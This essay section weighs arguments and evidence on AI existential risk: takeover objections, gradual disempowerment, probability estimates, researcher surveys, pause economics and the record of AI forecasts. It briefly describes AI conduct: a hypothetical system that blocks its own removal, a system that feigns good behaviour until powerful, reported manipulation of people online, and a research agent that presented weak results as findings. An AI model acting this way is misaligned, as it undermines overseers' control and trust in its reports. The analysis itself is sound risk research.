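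Yudkowsky usually replies that you can be sure a grandmaster will beat you at chess without being able to predict the moves, because if you could predict them, you would play as well as the grandmaster. This is true of chess, but chess has fixed rules, equal armies and a board both players can see. In a war, the cleverer side can lose because it runs out of fuel. The argument shows that the lack of a known plan doesn't prove safety, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone is enough to kill eight billion people spread over every continent. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against anyone who is confident of extinction.

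*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, describes physical limits on AI's ability to do without people. AI systems run on electricity, chips and cables that people produce and maintain. To do without people, a system would need automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and construction, along with the supply chains that connect them. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognize that it depends on humans, much as humans depend on plants for oxygen, and to preserve humanity. They also argue that people could intervene at each major step toward an automated economy.

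Robots have improved since 2023, but nobody has anything close to an automated supply chain. That is still a good reason to doubt that AI could soon kill everyone and carry on without us. It is a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. An AI system that depends on power-plant workers needs them to keep working, but they could do so without having a say in anything, as enslaved people did for the slaveholders who depended on them.

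The checkpoints also work only if people use them. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend training and software like those already used against phishing. These would help, but Benton writes that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet in recent incidents.

The long-range concern includes outcomes short of extinction. If the imagined system that handles purchasing, software and accounts for thousands of firms blocked attempts to remove it, and shops and hospitals could no longer order supplies without it, a government might have to choose between tolerating it and shutting down much of the economy. Most people would survive either choice, but they would have lost control over something they depend on, perhaps for a long time. This outcome would require a great many firms to rely on the same system with no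 working substitute, but it wouldn't require robot factories or a plan for a war.

An AI system could cause mass death without being highly intelligent. Richards and colleagues themselves warn that an AI with control over nuclear weapons could kill millions through unexpected behavior, and they think this is more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one. Such an event would be a reliability failure that harms a whole society.

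### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which no AI system seizes power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures have looked after people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. People can strike, refuse or leave, which gives them power even where they can't vote.

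If AI does more of the work, the power people have as workers and taxpayers shrinks. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms depends less on its citizens' goodwill, as some oil-rich states already do. Those firms then have more money to spend on influencing the rules, and the new rules make it easier to replace more workers. Each step can be legal and sensible for whoever takes it.

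This route doesn't need the first link, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked and people could still end up with little influence over the result. The fourth link takes a different form, because everyone may see what is happening while each company or country would lose too much by stopping alone. The Dutch benefits scandal showed on a small scale how an institution can keep harming people while its officials follow the rules. The parents it harmed eventually won because journalists, members of parliament and voters still had power over the government.

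An optimist would answer that the slow pace of change is a protection, because it gives voters decades to tax automated firms, share out the income or reserve certain decisions for people, and that democracies have adapted to large economic changes before. The disagreement is partly about whether voters would still have enough leverage by the time most of them saw the need to act.

AI companies provide some early evidence about the pressure to keep going. Benton writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic doubled its speed of development while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's pauses, however, show that a company can stop during a race, if only for days or weeks. Neither example is strong evidence about a whole economy, and there is no agreed measure of how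 much control people have over their institutions. A society could therefore lose much of that control without any single incident that a regulator could investigate.

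## Whether that risk can be given a probability

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is one of many. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has also put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, as Waymo can with crashes, because no such disaster has happened. What are these estimates based on, and should anyone use them to set policy?

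### Car insurance and poker

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say policymakers should not assign a probability to the risk of AI acting against human welfare. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the view that AI will spread over decades and stay under human control, much as electricity and the internet did.

A planner can compare policies by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An outcome with a value of U and a 10% chance of happening, for example, adds 0.1 × U to the total. The planner then picks the policy with the highest total, but this choice is only as reliable as the probability estimates behind it.

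Narayanan and Kapoor recognize two ways to justify a probability. The first is a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of many similar drivers. The second is an exact model, which requires no record of past events. If a poker player has seen six cards and four of them are hearts, nine of the 46 remaining cards are hearts, so the next card has a 9/46 chance, or 19.6%, of being a heart.

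An AI catastrophe has no useful reference class and no exact model, so the published probabilities are personal judgments, and they differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known people in the field: below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy. They differ partly because some people mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control.

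Multiplying the probabilities of the five links in the argument for the long-range concern gives an overall probability, but the result depends heavily on the estimate for each link. Suppose someone gives every link the same probability, assuming each time that the earlier links hold. At 25% a link, the total is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. At 63% it is about 10%, and at 90% it is 59%. Sensible people could disagree about whether a link deserves 25% or 63%, and their totals would then differ a hundredfold. Writing the argument out in steps helps them find where they disagree, but they need other evidence to settle who is right.

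### An asteroid and a war

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Unless somebody intervened, its path was already set, so the true chance was either 100% or 0%. The 2% reflected the limits of their measurements, and further observations soon ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade. That estimate mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more research is unlikely to bring it down to zero.

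Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the question. An impact by the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They think catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, because it depends on assumptions that may be false. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would trust such a system with important decisions without first trying it on lesser ones. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to get them quickly would soon be switched off and redesigned.

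That works well against a system that fails crudely, but less so against one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but in 2026 METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

There are really two distinctions here, and they don't line up:

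| Risk | What the number rests on | Could research show that the true risk is zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents | A very large reference class | No |
| Asteroid YR4 | An exact model of its orbit | Yes, and it did |
| Nuclear war | A little history and a lot of judgment | No |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Judgment | Yes, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |

Whether a risk is speculative doesn't determine how well its probability can be estimated. Astronomers had a very good estimate for the speculative risk that asteroid YR4 would hit Earth, while estimates for nuclear war, which isn't speculative, are poor. Calling AI catastrophe speculative therefore adds nothing to the complaint that its probabilities are ungrounded. It also doesn't make the risk unimportant, since astronomers responded to a speculative 2% chance of impact by observing the asteroid more closely.

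The asteroid comparison is also imperfect because YR4's path didn't depend on what anyone decided. The danger from AI depends partly on how trained systems behave, which researchers can study, and partly on what companies and governments choose to do, which is as hard to predict as a war. Even if research settled how the systems behave, the uncertainty about those choices would remain.

### What they would do instead

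Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities, so they want policymakers to reduce uncertainty. They recommend funding research on how people actually misuse AI, monitoring its use and failures, and telling researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. They also want resilience, meaning a society prepared to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not superintelligence is coming.

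They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies or countries. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, and that products relying on the same model would share its weaknesses. They also question whether the limits would be legitimate, because a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and attaching a made-up probability to such a belief doesn't justify the restriction.

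They acknowledge that one group of their proposals is a gamble. Spreading AI widely, including through models anyone can download, should help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That advice is sensible only if the superintelligence scenario is fairly unlikely, at least for the time being, so it depends on a rough probability even though they avoid giving one.

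### How far forecasters disagree about nuclear war

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of its objections is that nuclear war doesn't have a neat, objective probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

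History is of limited help in estimating such a risk. The rule that a fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a failure to show a failure rate below r also works for years. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. This shows only that the rate is probably below 3/77, or 3.9% a year, which still allows a 32% chance of such a war in a decade. Even this limit unrealistically assumes that the risk is the same every year. The AI Futures Project notes that a forecaster who relied only on the historical rate would ignore a leader announcing a nuclear attack on live television.

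It also argues against the distinction between the two kinds of risk. Someone who knew the whole future would give each disaster a probability of either 0% or 100%. Everyone else has to start from weak evidence in both cases and adjust. Both cases could also depend decisively on unknown facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents with goals.

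This makes the distinction less sharp, but we still know more about nuclear war than about the risk from AI. Estimates differ tenfold for nuclear war and ten-thousandfold for AI. We also know that nuclear weapons work, who has them, and roughly what they would do to a city. The AI Futures Project concedes that the AI risk is harder to estimate, but calls this a matter of degree.

The AI Futures Project's second objection is that even if the category made sense, dismissing every risk in it would be a mistake. Someone who treats a thing as safe because they are very unsure whether it is dangerous has made a confident forecast. This is right, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project admits that they never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks, and that this is its interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend whistleblower protections and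 warning systems, which would make little sense if they took the risk to be zero. The objection is stronger against their advice to spread powerful models widely.

### March 2020

The AI Futures Project quotes a March 3, 2020 column by the economist Tyler Cowen to show what can go wrong. Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of rising cases and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" saw that the world usually doesn't change fast, distrusted simple extrapolation and thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen hadn't decided who was right but was becoming more worried. Eight days later, the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic.

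The base-raters mistakenly treated gaps in the argument for a pandemic as reasons not to expect one, which resembles the reasoning the AI Futures Project objects to. But the growthers had much better evidence than anyone has about an AI takeover. Pandemics had happened before, doctors could see what the virus did to patients, and by early March it was spreading in several countries. Anyone could check the forecast against the next week's case count. So the example is good evidence against waiting for certainty, but it gives little reason to trust a figure like 10% for AI.

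The worried people in this example also turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project raises this objection itself, citing the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when some people feared that gas in the comet's tail would poison them. The group answers that it is asking people to use expert judgment, risk-benefit analysis and common sense, not to believe every warning.

That is a fair reply about the principle, but it doesn't settle the practical question, because people also used judgment and common sense in the false alarms. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. A proper test would be to collect warnings made in advance, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true. Precautions could still be worthwhile even if few did. If the harm a precaution would prevent is fifty times the burden it imposes, it is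 worth taking when more than one warning in fifty is right.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Even if nobody can calculate the risk, the opinions of people who build AI might be informative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who led the survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, paid participants and got answers from 15%. Each participant received one of three questions at random. The general one asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another asked about the next 100 years only, and the third asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI.

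The median of the 1,321 answers to the general question was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The researchers disagreed too much for 5% to be a good description of what they think as a group.

In the other versions of the question, the median was 5% for the outcome within the next 100 years and 10% for the outcome caused by inability to control AI. That inability is only one way the general outcome could happen, so the outcome can't be more likely from that cause than from all causes combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, and the answers suggest that mentioning a specific cause makes the outcome seem more likely.

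AI Impacts also discusses an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated the result.

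Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Her best evidence is that participants who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Strongly worried people therefore probably didn't produce the result, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

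A self-selected group can give a very different answer. When organizers asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a slightly altered version of the general question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Close agreement isn't necessarily reassuring either. Kauk asked 241 language models the general question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were presumably trained on the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. People who ask a chatbot for the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that human researchers agree on it.

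### Why only 3% name extinction

These results are often contrasted with a more recent paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", as an open question, and only about 3% named existential risk. The paper dates from March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024. The team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question.

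O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started their survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it. AI Impacts compares a 4% rate for that survey with 15% for its own, but the 4% includes only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues kept, while the 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. About 14% of those invited finished the AI Impacts survey, nearly three times the completion rate of the O'Donovan survey.

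The 3% and the 5% don't conflict, because they come from different survey questions. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Together, the surveys suggest that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but at least half don't consider the risk negligible.

The answers were also scattered. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of them, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Extinction came up in 3.4%. Related worries were counted separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these five categories make up at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one. So the extinction figure understates how many researchers have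 something like the long-range concern, though they are still a minority.

Only 4.0% of respondents named performance, the category for confident errors and other limits on accuracy, so the survey gives just as little support to the view that researchers worry mainly about reliability failures. Most of the common answers were about what people will do with AI, which neither side usually uses as an example.

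*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked directly about prematurity. In it, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 119%. Perhaps they thought that a few specialists should work on the danger while everyone else focused on other things.

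All this evidence is getting old. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the London survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the AI Impacts answers are older still. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests growing unease, but it doesn't give a probability, since someone might want to slow down because of a 2% risk or because of concern about jobs.

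### Choosing between 0.1% and 10%

Disagreement about a probability matters only where it changes a decision. As an example with invented figures, suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The expected loss is $100 billion at a probability of 0.1% and $10 trillion at 10%.

Let p be the probability, L the loss, f the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and C what the measure costs. It is worth its cost if

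p × f × L > C, which is the same as p > C/(f × L).

The last column of the table gives this break-even probability. The first measure also saves $8 billion by preventing ordinary crime, so it pays for itself even if the AI risk is zero.

| Measure (all figures illustrative) | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 0.1% | Benefit at 10% | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better defenses against hacking | $5 billion | 1% | $9 billion | $108 billion | 0% |
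| Incident reports and outside testing | $1 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $200 billion | 0.05% |
| A large safety research program | $20 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| A one-year pause in frontier training | $1 trillion | 30% | $30 billion | $3 trillion | 3.3% |
| A long ban on advanced AI | $20 trillion | 90% | $90 billion | $9 trillion | 22% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support the defenses and the testing, and both should oppose the ban. They disagree about the research program and the pause. The skeptic would only have to raise their estimate from 0.1% to just over 0.2% to support the program, but supporting the pause would require a 33-fold increase, to about 3.3%.

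The table can also show the value of learning which estimate is right. Suppose a government thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be correct. If it pauses now, it gains a net $2 trillion if the risk is 10% and loses $970 billion if the risk is 0.1%, an average gain of $515 billion. If it could learn the answer first, it would pause only if the risk were 10%, for an average gain of $1 trillion. The information is therefore worth up to $485 billion. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on reducing uncertainty, provided that the answer comes while a pause can still help.

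The other figures in the table are as uncertain as the probability. If the loss were ten times as large, every break-even point above zero would fall to a tenth of its value, and the ban would be worth it at any probability over 2.2%. People who count all the future lives that extinction would prevent put the loss far higher, so almost any measure is justified at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a reason to distrust the whole calculation.

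They also warn that some measures might increase the danger. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead and so raised the risk, f would be negative, and a higher estimate of p would make the pause look worse. Someone who believes this could agree with Hubinger about the size of the risk and still vote against the pause.

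## How earlier forecasts about AI and driverless cars turned out

Probabilities like Hubinger's 10% rest on judgment, so it helps to know how good people's judgment about AI has been. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe yet, but we can now check many forecasts about driverless cars and AI abilities, and people have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

### A million robotaxis by 2020

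In August 2016 Ford promised that driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals would carry passengers in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the end of 2020, the public in the United States could hail a car with nobody at the wheel mainly in part of the Phoenix area, where Waymo had opened its service in October. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company in 2022.

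On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to grade them every New Year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he recalled that he was reacting to hype, such as the belief that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear.

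*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), his latest, includes 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives, which he collected in 2017. None of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. In October Musk said the service would grow to 500 cars in Austin that year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet to 60.

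The record of none out of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the executives were watching the same technology and one another, and their forecasts were hardly independent. Brooks also grades strictly, using the 2017 meaning of "self-driving", which was a car that needed no human help and often one a family could own. Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck, so he doesn't count them as what the executives promised. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the cars needed staff to confirm that it was safe to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. So many requests piled up that stationary cars blocked the way.

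Brooks's own record benefits from the same strict standard. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because people help behind the scenes, though a passenger riding alone would probably consider the service driverless.

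Most of his predictions say "no earlier than" some year, so they can fail only if progress is fast. Someone who predicted "not before 2100" for everything would be right until one of those things happened. He expected electric cars to reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. In the available figures for 2025, the share was under 8.5%. He now says he was far too optimistic, but the prediction as he worded it is not at risk of being wrong.

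Skeptics have also claimed vindication too early. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) said they had been proved right because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be near. One robotaxi company, Cruise, did shut down, but Waymo kept operating and now has more than 4,000 cars. No AI winter followed. But progress has been slow. Tesla was supposed to have a million robotaxis by 2020. Waymo's cars were carrying some passengers on California's freeways by late 2025, but in November 2026 the state barred them from all of its freeways.

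### Moonshine

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction came from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed or bounced off, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

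The physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. While walking in London, he thought of a way around the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, and about 10^24 after 80 doublings. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. A team in Chicago achieved the first such chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than three years later.

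People who worry about AI like this story because a leading expert dismissed something that others would soon achieve. But Szilard, who had been right in 1933, later nearly gave up on the idea himself. He didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tried first did not. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there was no longer any need to keep it. Two chemists in Berlin were just then finding that uranium splits when neutrons hit it, and the news that proved him right came a few weeks later.

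In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". He was too optimistic because he underestimated what it would cost to run reactors safely. Rutherford had earlier been too pessimistic, having underestimated what physicists could do in a laboratory. We can't work out how often either mistake happens from two anecdotes. For that we need forecasts collected before anyone knew the outcomes.

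### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected probability forecasts on 172 questions from 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

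Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they had assigned to the results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
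| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Faster-than-expected progress in language models lies behind all four outcomes, so together they favor the experts over the superforecasters by about as much as a single question would, a factor of two to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been the product of their probabilities, about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. The outcomes would then have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures.

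The forecasters were slow to believe in some new technology but much too hopeful about machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes captured and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. These machines have to be financed, built and powered, whereas a better score on the MATH benchmark needs only a better model.

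Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the experts' higher estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe or the other group's lower ones.

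Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of "AI 2027", did unusually well at forecasting AI. In 2021 he described how he expected the next five years to go. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, though its author, Scott Alexander, worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario and is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, where anyone can check an AI's skill by playing against it. AI beat people at the game in 2022, three years earlier than he had forecast. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which depended on how people would use AI and respond to it, and that rise did not happen.

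### What both sides expected by 2029

In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint statement by three authors of "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) and the two authors of "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they failed to find any. Their statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, is a useful test because neither side can later say that the other wrote the forecast. They expected the following:

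- AI systems would match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks in the next few years, and possibly on all those in the leading companies' latest reports by 2027 or 2028.
- Even at the end of 2029, AI systems might not reliably handle errands such as booking a flight to Paris.
- "Strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.
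- In early 2029, AI systems would not be able to discover new science independently.
- Until strong AGI arrived, automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the parts left to people would hold it back.

The first expectation is coming true quickly. The statement listed ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, among the tests that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Models still fall short on other tests in the statement, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

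Narayanan and Kapoor warned in the same statement that a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could do the job the test imitates. A model might solve every problem in a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The forecast about discovery has proved the least accurate. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September a model helped OpenAI solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis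 Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

No person could check the proof by reading it. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the proof's more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

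This may not count as new science that AI discovered independently, because people chose the problems and Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. Someone could also say that mathematics isn't science. But I doubt anyone reading the joint statement in 2025 would have expected AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later, and the forecast holds only if "independently" is read very strictly.

Proofs suit AI unusually well. A model can try thousands of approaches and a checker can reject the ones that fail, so nobody has to judge which failures look promising. Most research has no such checker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. It used the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so that no model could look up the answers. An agent running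 Claude Opus 4.8 got six days on each question, $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without help, and its first ideas were close to the authors' own, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. In both runs the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small data sets it had assembled itself, and presented the weak results as findings. It had AI reviewers read its drafts dozens of times, and they raised many of the objections the authors later made. It responded mostly by adding caveats. It spent less than half of its model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures recurred.

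Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, have also argued for years that AI will change things gradually. Still, the marks were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them. A better objection is that companies have since released stronger models, and nobody has yet published a repeat of the study with those.

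### Booking a flight

The forecast about errands was only that it wouldn't be very surprising if AI still failed at them in 2029, so it is hard to refute. It concerns reliability, so a single booked flight wouldn't settle it. By the rule used earlier for Waymo's miles, an agent would need to make about 300 bookings in a row without an error to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

Published results so far are consistent with the joint statement. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, which is harder than booking a flight. A person had to step in once because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. In October 2026, chatbots still gave wrong or outdated facts in about one in seven answers about how to vote.

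OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). An agent that finishes 46% of such research tasks is very useful to a researcher who can check the results and discard the bad ones, but it would be useless for booking travel unsupervised.

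The joint statement attributes the gap to the long tail of rare situations, which also troubles robotaxis. A model can also improve on a benchmark because its makers have a score to aim at during training, but no score covers all the odd things that can happen on an airline's website. This probably explains much of why people often underestimated what AI would soon do on tasks with a checkable answer and often overestimated how soon it would work dependably in open settings. Brooks's forecast about San Francisco taxis is an exception, since Waymo did better there than he expected.

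### How the dates have moved

No one has built strong AGI, so that forecast has held so far, but some of the people who made it have changed their minds about it more than once.

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls after the most likely year when the event could be delayed by decades but can't come much sooner. By November 2025, the three who signed the joint statement had moved their medians two to four years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released the next month, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

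Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, this phase would start after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, in mid-2029. By July they had revised the pace to about 75%, which gives August 2027 to December 2028. They also expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress, before accounting for any help from AI.

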